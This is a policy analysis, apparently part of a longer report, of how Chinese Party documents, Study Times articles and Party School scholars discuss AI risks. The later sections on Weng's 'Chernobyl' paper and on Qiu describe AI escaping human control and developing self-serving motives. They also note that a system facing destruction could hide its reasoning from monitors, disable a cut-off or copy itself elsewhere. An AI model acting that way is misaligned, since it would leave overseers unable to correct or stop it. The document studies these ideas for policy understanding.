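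### AI after the Fourth Plenum

Xi explained the Fourth Plenum's recommendations in a speech to the Central Committee on 23 October 2025. The part the Party published, which appears earlier in the same reading list, includes a paragraph on development and security. Xi calls security the precondition of development and development the guarantee of security. He puts political security first and asks for better protection in key fields, but the published part does not mention AI. His formula is also less useful to a cautious official than the 2024 guide's warning, because it gives development and security equal weight.

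The economic plans that followed listed AI governance alongside measures for growth. The leadership's annual economic meeting in December 2025 set eight tasks for the coming year. "Improve AI governance" came under the second, innovation, immediately after a call to expand the use of AI across the economy. The eighth task, preventing risks, covered falling property markets and local government debt. The readout of a Politburo meeting on 28 April 2026 used the same arrangement, with AI governance in a paragraph on modern industry and financial risks in a separate paragraph.

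AI safety is less prominent here than in the Third Plenum decision, where it appeared near food poisoning and epidemics, probably because these are different types of document. The 2024 decision covered nearly every area of policy, while the December and April meetings were about the economy, where "risk" usually means debt. Xi also mentioned AI's "latent hidden dangers" in his January 2026 speech on the Fourth Plenum, so the leadership had not dropped the subject. Still, an official who read only the economic texts would learn that governing AI is part of promoting it.

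In April 2026, for China's annual National Security Education Day, the Party website published a long article on Xi's Comprehensive National Security Concept. Beijing Institute of Technology later included it in *2026年5月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026), a packet for Party branches. The article says the doctrine covers 20 key fields and names nine, from politics and the military to technology and the internet. AI is not one of the nine but appears later under "emerging fields", together with gene technology and 6G networks.

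The article describes the dangers briefly and in general terms. It says these technologies bring "new issues" in security, social governance and ethics. The Chinese word for "issues" is 课题, the same mild word Xi used in his 2018 letter to the World AI Conference. The article then quotes Xi's instruction from January 2026 to guard against "related risks" in future industries. That wording comes from the official summary, so readers of the article did not see Xi's reference to technology out of control.

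The remedies mentioned in the passage are a government policy to steer AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction, a revised cybersecurity law, and guidance on sending car data abroad. These are mostly ordinary tools for protecting networks and data. The passage does not describe an AI system acting on its own.

The three lists of AI risks that officials could have read in 2024 and 2026 differ more in subject than in seriousness. The 2024 explainer put jobs first and privacy second, Zhuang began with leaked personal information, and the 2026 article began with security in general. None of them discusses what an AI system might do without being told to, although the specialists who drafted the 2024 framework had already raised that question. The omission probably reflects what the Party chose to explain to a general audience of officials, rather than ignorance.

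### Authority and belief

A passage in the study guide is better evidence of the leadership's position than an article in *Study Times*, because the guide has Xi's name on it and explains a decision that officials must carry out. Lecturers and local offices can safely repeat its wording, which is not always true of a professor's. If the guide includes an instruction not to sacrifice safety for growth, that was the approved position in August 2024.

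Officials may not agree with the approved answers in these texts. They study them because their Party branch tells them to, and the branch records the session. The May 2026 packet includes a link to an online self-test on the Fourth Plenum. Officials can score well on such a test by remembering the text, whether or not they believe it.

Experts who write about the clause have also drawn quite different lessons from it. Zhang and Li describe an AI oversight system as a necessary response to AI's dangers, but also as a first step toward removing institutional obstacles and releasing new sources of economic growth. They propose "responsible" regulation that helps society develop, led by the government with help from markets and communities. An official could agree with all of this and still treat oversight mainly as a way to help the AI industry, which the study guide's warning about the downsides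 of growth was presumably meant to discourage.

Officials' later actions are better evidence than the texts they read, and the record is mixed. Sheehan suggested watching whether China would create or strengthen institutions that test advanced AI for dangerous abilities. Beijing's city government set up an institute for AI safety and governance on 3 September 2024, less than two months after the plenum. Shanghai founded a similar laboratory, sometimes mentioned alongside Beijing's, on 8 July, a week before the plenum began, so the plenum's decision cannot have prompted it. By the end of the year China still had no national AI safety institute.

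Work on standards moved faster than legislation. In January 2025, the committee behind the 2024 framework published a draft list of possible AI safety standards, some of which would cover loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. The government had listed a national AI law as "under preparation" in May 2024, but in July, the month of the plenum, an official in the national legislature indicated a preference for applying existing laws flexibly and making small changes.

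## AI risks in Study Times articles

Authors in *Study Times* do not have to explain a particular decision, so they can choose which dangers of AI to write about. After ChatGPT became famous, Li Chunyan wrote about the dangers in international propaganda. Zhang Donggang, the Party secretary of Renmin University in Beijing, wrote a front-page article in May 2026 about AI in the social sciences. University administrators in almost any country would recognize the risks he lists.

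*Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang Donggang, 2026) is the only Study Times article whose wording can be followed closely here. Li's argument comes from a South China Morning Post news report, Jane Cai's *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’*. A third article is mentioned briefly in *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems*, published by The Common Sense, a South African news site. Nine searches for reprints, which other Party websites mark 来源：学习时报 ("source: Study Times"), found no others. None of the searches used the Chinese words for employment or data security.

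| Date | Author and post | Main subject | Risks, in the order named | Xi statement quoted | AI acting on its own, or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably 2023 | Li Chunyan, post not reported | AI-generated content in international communication | "Value defects" in the content | None reported | None reported |
| Probably late 2025 | Not reported | AI that carries Party values | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
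| 25 May 2026 | Zhang Donggang, Party secretary of Renmin University | AI and the social sciences | Dependence on algorithms, misuse of generated content, unequal access to technology | One on philosophy and social science, none on AI | None in the introduction, the first part or the opening of the second |

*Study Times* publishes about 150 issues a year, so three articles are too few to show which risks it covers most often or leaves out. They can still show what its editors have considered fit for officials to read.

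### Propaganda and public opinion

Li wanted China's propaganda officials to pay more attention to what applications such as ChatGPT produce, and to use the technology to "guide international discourse". According to Cai, Li expected AI-generated content to change international communication profoundly. Li also thought that using the technology well would affect China's global "discourse right", the Party's term for the power to get its own account of events heard and accepted.

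Most of this is about opportunity, but Li also warns of "value defects" in AI-generated content, which Chinese media should make up for by checking content more strictly. Cai's report gives no example of a value defect. In an article for propaganda officials, the term probably means text that contradicts the Party's positions or repeats Western assumptions about China. If so, Li treats a political error as a fault in the product, much as an engineer would treat an invented fact. Propaganda editors already read everything before it goes out, so an official could follow Li's advice without learning anything about how a language model works.

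Li probably wants officials to check AI-generated content more carefully. Cai's report says that Li wants them to be "more cautious about censoring" it, which in English sounds like a plea for less censorship, but the report's opening summary says that Chinese media should strengthen scrutiny.

The concern predates ChatGPT. Cai mentions as background that Xi told Politburo members in 2019 to use AI in gathering, producing and distributing news, and to use mainstream values to "harness algorithms". Editors then had to worry about which articles algorithms would recommend, but by the time Li wrote, algorithms could also write articles.

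The third *Study Times* article seems to belong to the same line of thought, though the evidence for this is poor. The Common Sense, a news site, describes the article as the "ideological framework" for AI systems that reflect and promote the Party's values. The article came out shortly after a Politburo meeting where, according to the site, leaders discussed how AI could monitor public opinion and help the state intervene before dissent grew. Xi's remarks about "internet chaos" in the same report suggest the meeting was the November 2025 study session on governing the internet.

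The news site concludes that the Party sees AI as a tool of social control, but this is the site's own interpretation, and it gives no author or title for the *Study Times* article. It also describes *Study Times* as "close to" the Party, although the Party's own school publishes the newspaper. The idea of AI with Party values was not new in 2025. Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023.

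English-language news outlets outside mainland China picked out these two articles, and their readers are likely to find propaganda and surveillance more newsworthy than factory safety or local data rules. The two articles are therefore not enough to conclude that *Study Times* is mainly worried about ideology. An official who reads every issue may well see a different mixture of topics.

### Zhang Donggang's article, paragraph by paragraph

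Zhang's article is less newsworthy and probably closer to what officials usually read. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, published it in Chinese and English. Xi used the title's phrase "autonomous knowledge system" (自主知识体系) when he visited Renmin University in April 2022. The phrase means a body of Chinese concepts and theories that does not depend on foreign scholarship. Zhang, the university's Party secretary, is writing about how to carry out an instruction Xi gave there, and he discusses AI mainly as a means of doing so.

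Zhang opens the introduction by describing the spread of generative AI through every part of society, then quotes Xi, who called philosophy and the social sciences "important instruments" for understanding and transforming the world. The quotation comes from a speech on the social sciences in May 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released, and is the only one from Xi in the introduction, the first part and the opening of the second. Zhang puts it between two sentences about AI, so a hurried reader could easily take it for a comment on the technology.

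Zhang uses the quotation to support a claim about who should guide AI. If the social sciences help drive history, as Xi says, then social scientists can expect a say in the most important technology of the day. Zhang also argues that AI and the social sciences should shape each other. AI should give Chinese scholarship "new energy", while the social sciences should lead AI's healthy development and make sure that it serves Chinese modernization. Zhang adds these claims to Xi's sentence, and they suit the interests of someone who heads a university best known for the social sciences.

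In the first part of the article, Zhang uses Marxist theory to argue that scholarship has to change. Zhang calls AI a breakthrough in productive forces and a form of "general intellect", Marx's term for a society's accumulated knowledge built into its machines. In Marxist theory, a change in how people produce things leads to changes in the "superstructure" of law, politics and ideas. Zhang counts the social sciences as part of the superstructure and concludes that AI will "inevitably" reshape them. Presenting this change as a law of history makes it hard to ask whether universities should adopt AI more slowly.

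**Research methods.** In the next paragraph, Zhang says that AI has given scholars new objects of study, such as people's interactions with machines and the data trails people leave. He adds that knowledge can now "emerge" from huge amounts of data, which challenges the traditional belief that there is no cognition without theory.

Zhang presents this as progress, but the claim is more delicate than he acknowledges. The Party expects Chinese social scientists to start from Marxist theory. If software can find reliable patterns in society without any theory, a researcher might reasonably ask why the official one is needed. He does not list this problem among AI's risks.

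**The production of knowledge.** Zhang compares traditional scholarship to a "handicraft workshop", in which one person works slowly for a small audience. AI can translate and summarize findings and deliver them to the people who need them. It can also suggest research questions by searching the academic literature, analysing trends and monitoring public opinion. Zhang treats this monitoring as a source of research topics, while The Common Sense treats it as a way to contain dissent.

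**The evaluation of scholars.** Zhang then proposes using algorithms to help judge academic work. They would check whether a paper follows the rules, assess its originality and measure its influence. The system would also track research as it happens and build an "academic growth file" on each scholar, which the university could use in personnel decisions. Zhang hopes this will end the habit of judging an article by the journal that printed it, or judging quality by numbers, although his system would itself collect many more numbers.

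Zhang doesn't discuss risks until the start of the second part, where he spends two sentences on them. He first says that AI conceals risks that people cannot ignore. He then gives three examples: dependence on algorithms may weaken researchers' "subjectivity", misuse of generated content may erode originality, and unequal access to technology may strengthen the "Matthew effect", the tendency of academic resources to go to those who already have them.

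Zhang concludes from these risks that AI must serve the core goal of building an autonomous knowledge system, so that its use proceeds "steadily, securely and under control". This conclusion does not follow very well. A scholar who lets a chatbot write a paper on Chinese concepts depends on the algorithm as much as one who lets it write about foreign concepts, and a poor provincial college would still lack computing power. The risks are real, but their role in the argument is mostly to lead back to a goal the Party had already set.

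### Who hands judgement to the machine

Zhang lists dependence on algorithms first, and it is the closest he gets to the fear that officials will let machines make their decisions. He appears to use "subjectivity" to mean a person's capacity to think and decide as the one in charge. A researcher who accepts the topic, literature and summary that the software offers saves time at each step but gives up much of that capacity.

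But Zhang applies the warning only to researchers. University managers, many of them cadres, would use his evaluation system and rely on an algorithm to judge whether someone's work is original. A bad score could damage a career. Zhang calls the arrangement "human-machine collaborative evaluation", so he expects people to take part, but he does not say whether the committee can overrule a poor score, or whether the scholar can see the score and appeal.

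A system that continuously ranks people and stores the results matters more to the readers of *Study Times* than plagiarism does, because many of them manage staff and such a system would also be useful in a government office. The article discusses it in the part about AI's benefits.

### Foreign technology, data and jobs

Zhang's subject is intellectual independence, but he does not warn, in his list of risks or the pages leading up to it, that foreign AI models will bring foreign ideas into Chinese research. Li's reported article is about an American product, yet its main message to officials is to understand the technology behind it and use it better. Both authors seem to see China falling behind as the greater danger.

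Other Party theorists start from the same worry. Li Shenglong, in *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics*, a piece on the Marxism Research Network website, introduces the subject with Xi's instruction of April 2025 to "face up to gaps" and redouble efforts in AI. Xi's sentence about unprecedented risks came from the same session and would have suited an article on governance at least as well. (Nothing shows that Li Shenglong's piece ran in *Study Times*, so it is useful only for comparison.)

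Zhang's list of risks omits unemployment. He describes AI replacing the scholar's "handicraft workshop", but he is discussing how scholars will work, not how many a university will need. The omission is weak evidence of the newspaper's attitude to jobs. The subject is not taboo, since the official explainer on the 2024 Third Plenum decision put employment first among AI's risks.

Zhang's article treats data mostly as a resource. His evaluation system depends on collecting it on a massive scale, and leaks are not among his three risks. Another text from the Marxism Research Network, about political education, lists data leaks as a risk and calls for strict control over data on students' "ideological trends" and progress in their studies. The writer wants to protect these records and assumes that schools should collect them. As with Li Shenglong's piece, there is no sign that *Study Times*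 published this text.

### AI that acts on its own

Zhang uses 自主 ("autonomous") in the title of his *Study Times* article to describe China's independence from foreign scholarship. A search for that word will therefore return the article, although it does not discuss autonomous AI. He describes machines that assess, recommend and translate, but always on tasks that a person has given them. When he asks for something to proceed "under control", he is referring to how scholars use AI, not to whether anyone can stop an AI system.

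The text on political education comes closer. It lists "autonomous decision-making by algorithmic models", along with the flow of data between platforms, as a new phenomenon that brings risks. In context, though, the risks are leaked data, biased algorithms and content that breaks the rules. "Autonomous decision-making" here means software that sorts students or answers them without a teacher checking each decision. Nothing in the passage suggests a system that pursues its own aims or resists correction. The proposed remedies are also general: research, ethical standards, monitoring and supervision.

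So an official could read about autonomous AI in a Party text and think of the danger as a data breach. Weng, the doctoral student at the School, had compared AI's worst case to Chernobyl in an academic journal a year before Zhang's article. Zhang had little reason to mention catastrophe in an article about scholarship, so the omission is not evidence that the newspaper's editors rejected the idea.

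### Before and after Xi's Shanghai speech

All three *Study Times* articles appear to predate 17 July 2026, when Xi told the World AI Conference that AI must stay under human control. It is therefore unclear whether the newspaper's writers changed their language after the speech. Two *People's Daily* articles give some idea of what changes to look for.

The first, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* ("Safeguarding High-Quality AI Development with High-Level Security"), ran on 16 June 2026, a month before the speech. It opens by claiming that AI is redrawing the boundaries of national security. It supports this with Xi's 2018 instruction to study and prevent AI's "potential risks", although his newer line on "unprecedented" risks had been available for more than a year. The author may have preferred the older quotation because it mentions national security, which Xi's 2025 remarks on risk did not.

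By December, the quotations came from Xi's latest speech, given in Shanghai. Zhang Hongshi (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding Up the Building of a Safe and Controllable System for AI Development"), quotes it on endogenous and derivative risks and on human control. Zhang heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial research body, and quoting the leader's latest speech is routine for such an author. Zhang's additions are more useful, because Xi had not said which dangers belonged in his two categories.

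Zhang Hongshi's first group, "endogenous and application risks", covers models that invent facts, misuse of data, and deepfakes. The derivative risks are harms to public safety and ethics that follow from malicious use or from systems going out of control (系统失控). It is slightly strange that Zhang treats loss of control as a cause of social harm, alongside malicious use, rather than as a flaw inside the system. Zhang does not explain how a system might get out of control and moves straight on to management.

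Zhang Hongshi's measures are more concrete than anything in Zhang Donggang's paragraph on risk. Zhang Hongshi wants safety requirements to cover a model's whole life, from development to retirement. High-risk systems should be closely monitored, audited using stored records, and given a "human backstop" (人工兜底), which presumably means a person who takes over when the system fails. Developers should also work on recognizing abnormal behaviour and on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The article does not mention AI agents, but these precautions would be sensible against an agent that exceeded its instructions and just as useful against an ordinary malfunction.

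Two authors writing about somewhat different subjects do not establish a trend, even in the *People's Daily*. Zhang Hongshi also used the speech selectively. The article omits Xi's complaint, in the same passage, about countries that stretch the concept of national security. It later makes protecting China's own national security a condition of working with other countries on AI safety.

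## AI catastrophe in research by Party School scholars

Zhang Hongshi listed systems going out of control among AI's risks but did not explain how that could happen. Journal articles allow more detail. Weng, the doctoral student who warned of an AI "Chernobyl accident", spends ten pages on what might cause such an accident and how to design against it.

Weng was studying national security policy and law at the Central Party School. *China Soft Science* received his paper on 9 April 2025, about two weeks before the Politburo's session on AI, and he revised it by 29 May. He had time to add Xi's line about unprecedented risks, but the published paper does not quote Xi. He relies mostly on sociologists, philosophers and legal scholars. The main Party idea in the paper is "bottom-line thinking", which he takes quite literally to mean that someone has to describe the worst outcome so that officials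 can plan from it.

### The Chernobyl comparison

Weng starts from "reflexive" modernization, the sociological idea that modern societies produce the forces that threaten them. He cites the British sociologist Anthony Giddens on the dark side of modernity and treats Chernobyl as painful proof. Nuclear power was a great achievement of modern engineering and led to a disaster, so AI, as another such achievement, could lead to one too. In his view, earlier researchers had discussed runaway machines, biased algorithms and the political risks of foreign chatbots, but had not planned for an accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

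Weng makes little use of the actual Chernobyl accident. In April 1986, the reactor's operators were running a test with some safety systems switched off. Soviet specialists already knew of a dangerous flaw in the reactor's design, but nobody had properly warned the operators. This failure to pass on information within the state would have been a useful case for a scholar at a school for officials, but Weng writes much more about opaque algorithms than about institutions that withhold bad news.

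Other Chinese scholars distrust nuclear comparisons altogether. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Trap of Nuclear Analogies") that people who stress how disruptive AI and nuclear technology are tend to overlook how differently the two work and cause harm. They also warn against treating AI competition between China and the United States as a second Cold War. They mainly oppose copying nuclear arms control, which Weng does not propose. But their point about the differences between the technologies applies to him too, because a reactor has one site and one operator, while thousands of organizations may be running the same AI model.

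### Why two stages are too few

According to Weng, governments usually control a risk in two stages, which he calls process and result. In the process stage, the authorities watch a danger develop and decide whether to step in, without waiting for certainty. In the result stage, they choose measures to suit the harm they expect. They often begin with drastic measures to stop the danger quickly, and later turn to repairing the damage those measures did to people's rights.

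Weng thinks this approach is too narrow in two ways. First, the authorities pay too little attention to who or what is causing the risk. He says that rules on biosafety or data become mere declarations if they do not hold laboratories and companies properly responsible. Second, the authorities treat the harm as the end of the matter, although it can set off a new chain of events. After the Chernobyl disaster, which Weng does not mention here, people were still dealing with contaminated land decades later.

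His scheme has four stages: actor, process, result, and process again. Officials first examine where the risk comes from, then try to stop it from causing harm, and finally try to keep any harm from passing to later generations.

Weng changes what he means by 主体 ("actor"). When he criticizes existing rules, the actors are laboratories, companies that handle data, and network operators. When he turns to AI, the actor is mostly the AI system itself, but a regulator can't fine a model as it can a company. Weng partly recognizes this difficulty, saying that AI has no legal personality and that its designers cannot fully foresee what it will do, so the usual way of assigning responsibility fails.

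In Weng's account, two features make AI a dangerous actor. The first, which he calls "cognitive asymmetry", is that people and AI systems reach conclusions in such different ways that neither can fully follow the other. He expects people who depend on AI to swing between blind obedience and suspicion. The second is that AI decisions can be irreversible. A self-driving car may identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, which leaves no time for anyone to correct a faulty sensor. Small errors can then grow, because a system may learn to repeat its mistakes, and several systems working together may behave in ways nobody could predict from any one of them.

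### Transparency, prevention and blocking

Weng sets a standard for each step from one stage to the next, and transparency is the standard for the step from actor to process. He wants independent auditors to trace how a system reached a decision, without companies having to publish their source code. He compares this to building codes, which require architects to plan fire exits from the start. He also wants the system to show users what it is about to do and why, and every piece of data to carry a record of its origin and past uses.

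Most of the measures against catastrophe fall under prevention, which covers the step from process to result. Weng defines a safety threshold as the last point in a particular system's development at which people can still control its risks. He wants a "breathing" threshold that changes with the system's internal state, its surroundings and its record of past incidents. He rejects fixed thresholds because a strict one would hold back the technology and any fixed one could become useless when conditions change. Under his proposal, whoever changes the threshold must explain why to outside reviewers, and users should be able to see the current safety level.

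He asks designers to treat extreme scenarios as certain to happen and to assume that an AI agent will keep getting worse after it crosses the threshold. He proposes monitoring a system's underlying reasoning as well as its output, building in an ethics check that it cannot bypass, and fitting important systems with a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like a circuit breaker. Models that can write code on their own would count as high-risk and face a monthly "cognitive audit". Companies that make robots would pay a deposit in proportion to the maximum damage their machines could do, and developers would bear lifelong responsibility for extreme accidents.

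Redundancy means keeping several kinds of protection, because copies of the same safety module could all fail in the same way. Weng compares it to a climber carrying ropes made of different materials. A city that runs on the latest algorithm should keep a simple offline version that can maintain the water and electricity supply. For each danger, developers should offer at least three technically different solutions, and outside testers should choose the best combination.

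The last standard, blocking, covers the step from result back to process. Here Weng considers what AI leaves to future generations: energy use, "ethical debt" such as biased systems and stolen privacy, and a society with less need for human work. His proposals include higher energy taxes on wasteful systems, a retraining fund financed from AI's profits, and rules on how much contact kindergarten children must have with human teachers. Many of these are reasonable, but they have little to do with a sudden catastrophe, and they make "bottom line" a rather vague term. If bottom-line planning covers both the carbon emissions from training a model and the escape of AI from human control, the term does not help an official decide which to work on first.

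### A medical AI in the four-stage scheme

Weng's scattered remarks on medical AI cover most of the four stages, though he does not follow any one system through all of them. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system trained on biased data to suggest diagnoses. The system treats a rare symptom as decisive, and the doctors cannot tell why.

In the first step, outside auditors trace the diagnosis back through the system and find the biased records. The system must also show the reasons for its diagnosis, so a doctor may notice the odd emphasis before anyone is hurt. If a patient has already received the wrong treatment, a court can use the records to help decide whether to blame the data supplier, the engineers or the hospital.

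For prevention, the monitors tighten the system's limits when they detect errors accumulating. The ethics check examines each diagnosis before the doctor sees it, and after a set number of consultations a human doctor has to review one. If the system fails badly, the cut-off stops it and the hospital switches to a simpler backup.

In the last step, if patients are still harmed, the developer has to pay into a fund for them before it can launch its next version, and its later products face stricter checks. The hospital keeps human doctors involved in diagnosis so that they don't lose the skill. Weng also worries that a future "super AI" might decrypt and misuse the patients' biometric data.

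This is a fairly sensible plan for medical safety, and the regular check by a doctor requires no new technology. But wrong diagnoses could become a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl only if thousands of hospitals depended on the same model. For an emergency of that size, Weng proposes that any region that detects an extreme risk could freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide until experts had assessed them. A freeze would also take a diagnostic tool away from every hospital using it at once, possibly including many where it worked well. The simple backups would reduce the disruption, but Weng does not discuss when a shutdown might do more harm than the fault.

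### Misuse, malfunction or AI against its operators

Most of the accidents in Weng's paper are malfunctions. He says that both sudden crises and slowly building threats come from AI's technical characteristics. His examples are a car that misreads a road sign, a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash, and a military drone that attacks the wrong target. In each case the system makes a mistake, and neither the people involved nor the machine intends the harm. These examples are close to a definition that Tsinghua CISS's glossary quotes from a white paper on AI agents. It describes an agent that leaves its set course because of a mismatched objective, poor management of resources or "evolutionary drift", with unpredictable physical consequences.

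Weng says very little about misuse in the paper. He mentions the possible abuse of biometric data, and his survey of earlier research includes a legal scholar's fear that foreign AI such as ChatGPT could bring in hostile ideology. He does not discuss criminal gangs or terrorists with bioweapons.

Weng defines the worst case as the collapse of human values, technology and social order after AI breaks through human control. In his conclusion, he imagines AI as an opponent and suggests that people in crucial fields might live entirely apart from it, like the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's science fiction novels, who keep their plans secret from an alien enemy. AI could then never learn how these people think, and they would be humanity's last "weapon" for resisting it. He admits that this sounds like science fiction.

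The feared accident starts as a technical failure, such as a misread road sign, and ends with the collapse of social order and AI beyond human control, possibly working against people. Weng does not explain how one leads to the other. His survey of earlier research contains two possible links: the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that AI might improve itself faster than people could control it, and work by Dario Amodei and colleagues on systems that pursue their training goals in ways their designers did not intend. Weng summarizes both near the beginning but does not build his later argument on either.

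The missing step weakens some of Weng's remedies. He wants AI to carry the stamp "loss of control means self-destruction" (失控即自毁), which he expects will make a system pull back before it crosses the line. This threat can only deter a system that acts to avoid being destroyed, and such a system would also have a reason to hide its reasoning from the monitors or disable the device. An ethics check that AI cannot bypass would solve much of the problem, but engineers do not know how to build one. The physical cut-off and the offline backup are more convincing because they do not need the AI's cooperation, although a cut-off would do little to stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

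### Who sets the threshold, and who can stop a project

Weng is less specific about institutions than about devices, and he does not name a body that sets the safety threshold. He addresses his moral demands to designers, so companies would probably adjust their own limits and explain the changes to outside reviewers. They would also have to compensate users when a change made the service worse. This protects users but makes it expensive to tighten the limits, which is presumably not what he wants.

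The definition is also hard to apply. If the threshold is the last point at which people can still control the risks, someone has to know in advance where control would fail. Weng's monitors would help with faults that build up gradually. A sudden jump in ability would be harder to handle, and Weng says that people's capacity to predict AI's development is fundamentally limited.

In *分布式AI治理* ("Distributed AI Governance"), Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives a reason for leaving some decisions to companies. She argues that regulators understand complicated uses of AI far less well than the organizations involved, and have weaker incentives to govern AI than companies have to develop it. She proposes many small communities whose members follow shared rules and use technical means to show they are trustworthy. Reputation and competition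 would encourage companies to join. But she considers state power indispensable where AI causes serious problems of safety, ethics or values. By that reasoning, a hospital could help set the limits for its diagnostic tool, but the developer should not set the threshold for a catastrophe alone.

An organization outside government can also set thresholds. In July 2026, Concordia AI launched the second version of its platform for monitoring advanced AI, and in August it reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold. Publishing such results warns officials, but someone with legal authority still has to act on the warning.

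Weng does not say who that would be. His physical cut-offs act automatically, and his global freeze begins when "any region" detects an extreme risk. Nearly all his emergency measures apply to systems already in use. He wants stricter checks on new products from companies with a bad record, but he gives no official the power to cancel a project while a company is still training the model. Concordia AI reports in *AI Safety in China #24* that a senior Chinese legal scholar answered much more directly, arguing that the central government should have authority to pause development. In China's political system, the central government is a more natural holder of that power than a network of regions, many of which would be abroad.

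The same newsletter describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that highly capable AI could escape control, but gives the risk medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near future. Weng's rule is to plan as if the worst were certain. The think tank's approach lets officials divide a limited budget between several potentially terrible dangers, but it depends on estimating their likelihood correctly. AI changes so quickly that a low estimate can go out of date before a ministry finishes building its safeguards. Weng's rule makes more sense for cheap precautions like backups than for expensive ones like a worldwide freeze.

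### Wang Yukai and other Party School authors

A worldwide freeze would also need an agreement between governments that compete over AI. Wang Yukai (2026), a retired professor at the Central Party School, lists that competition as one of six obstacles in *全球AI治理面临的共同议题及应对策略* ("Common Issues and Response Strategies in Global AI Governance"). Four of the six concern rules and the bodies that make them: technology changes faster than governance, laws are incomplete, the parties involved coordinate poorly, and countries fight over international standards. The other two are opaque algorithms and the gap between rich and poor countries.

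Wang's abstract does not mention loss of control, and it is not one of the six problems he puts first, though he could discuss it elsewhere in the article. Most of his remedies are things he says China is already doing, and he starts from the familiar principle of balancing development and security. An official could learn from Wang why AI is hard to regulate without learning what an AI disaster might look like.

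Xu Hao, who teaches emergency management at the Central Party School, and Hu Xiaoyi, who teaches philosophy at the Zhejiang provincial Party School, describe a "safety paradox" in using AI to manage urban risks. In *人工智能赋能城市安全风险治理的运行机制与治理困境* ("How AI Supports the Governance of Urban Safety Risks, and the Difficulties of Governing It", *Urban Problems*, 2024), they argue that AI makes cities safer by collecting and analysing data and helping officials respond precisely, but that automation brings a risk of loss of control and autonomy goes together with dependence on the technology.

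This idea is useful for officials because a city that relies on AI to detect floods and fires is in more danger when the AI fails. But the paper's summary treats loss of control as one of AI's inner contradictions and offers no specific remedy for it. The closest practical problem it discusses is the "reliability and stability" of AI systems, which is how an engineer would describe a malfunction.

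He Zhe, a professor of national governance at the Central Party School, contributed to a 2025 feature on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, *DeepSeek突破背后的人工智能发展与治理变革* ("AI Development and Governance Reform Behind DeepSeek's Breakthrough"), in the journal *E-Government*. He expects people to connect to powerful AI almost everywhere, as they now do to the electricity grid. He accepts humanoid robots and brain interfaces as part of this future, but is uneasy about connecting everything to AI. He thinks a robot dog, or even a tree, that could talk to people and was cleverer than they were would seriously disturb ordinary life. He wants lawmakers to consider such uses one by one.

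The next contributor to the feature, Qiu Lin of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is blunter. Qiu welcomes "AI civil servants" but warns against assuming that AI will always serve people. Once AI becomes more intelligent than humans, Qiu writes, it will develop motives to serve itself, and ethics committees will have to make sure it keeps working for society. Weng's conclusion comes close to this warning, but He's recommendations on connected devices and the abstracts by Wang and by Xu and Hu contain nothing like it.

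| Author | Post | Main risks | Main remedies | AI out of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng | Doctoral student, Central Party School | Sudden failures, slowly building harms, burdens on later generations | Audits, moving thresholds, cut-offs, backups, lifelong liability | The worst case |
| Wang | Retired professor, Central Party School | Slow governance, opaque algorithms, incomplete laws, poor coordination, rivalry over rules, digital divide | Central planning, better rules and standards, technical coordination, help for those behind | Not in the abstract |
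| Xu and Hu | Central and Zhejiang Party Schools | Data leaks and lost privacy, unreliable systems, outdated laws | Data protection, more reliable systems, regulation | A contradiction within AI |
| He | Professor, Central Party School | Disruption from very intelligent connected devices | Laws on what may connect to AI and for which uses | Not in the recommendations on devices |

None of the four papers is mainly about the Party's control of ideas. Weng's comes closest to national security in the usual sense, since it belongs to a state-funded project on national security law, but it mentions ideology only when reviewing other people's work. Chinese scholars do write about the subject elsewhere. *人工智能时代主流意识形态传播中的风险及其化解路径* ("Risks in Spreading Mainstream Ideology in the AI Era"), which has no known link to a Party school, warns that the Party's message could go unheard or lose its credibility,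 and bases its solution on stronger Party leadership. It names five dangers, each beginning with the character 失 ("lose"), but *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") is not among them.

### Whose views these are

Weng's paper is weak evidence of the School's position. He was a student when he wrote it, and he published it in a journal that the School does not run. The National Social Science Fund funded the work, which shows that the state wanted research on national security law, but not that anyone in the leadership agreed with him about Chernobyl or Wallfacers. Still, a doctoral student at the Party's highest school could publish a paper about humans resisting AI in a Chinese policy journal, under his own name and department, so the subject was not forbidden in at least this case.

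Wang has much better connections. He served two terms on a national expert committee that advised on informatization, the government's term for the spread of digital technology, and the National Social Science Fund helped fund the project that produced his article. His views are therefore more likely to resemble what officials hear from senior advisers. But advisers do not decide policy, and because Wang is retired, he has even less claim to speak for the School than a professor who still teaches there.

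Wang's choice of journal does not add much authority either. The Tianjin Party School's journal had also published *风险演化与系统响应* ("Risk Evolution and Systemic Response"), an article on AI in local government by Zhang Hui and Ji Hongmei (2025) of Hubei Engineering University. Because Party school journals accept work by outsiders, readers have to check where each author works before treating an article as Party School research. Even a Party School scholar may teach something more cautious in class, where officials are more likely to expect the approved answer than a new theory of catastrophe.

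## AI in officials' courses and Party committee study sessions

Some Party committees put their study packets online, and local newspapers report on AI courses for officials. The packets are good evidence of which texts people received, but the newspaper reports are weaker evidence of what was taught, since the reporter decides which lessons to mention.

### Xi's Shanghai speech at Jishou University

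On 29 July 2026, twelve days after Xi spoke at the World AI Conference, the Party committee of Jishou University in Hunan province held its thirteenth meeting of the year. The first agenda item was to study his speech. Two university offices, including the propaganda department, had prepared a packet marked "internal material" for the meeting.

Apart from the cover, the packet contains only Xi's speech, five pages taken from the 18 July issue of Xinhua's daily newspaper. The compilers added no introduction, notes or discussion questions, and nothing about how the university should use AI. The members may have discussed all of this at the meeting, but the packet includes no minutes.

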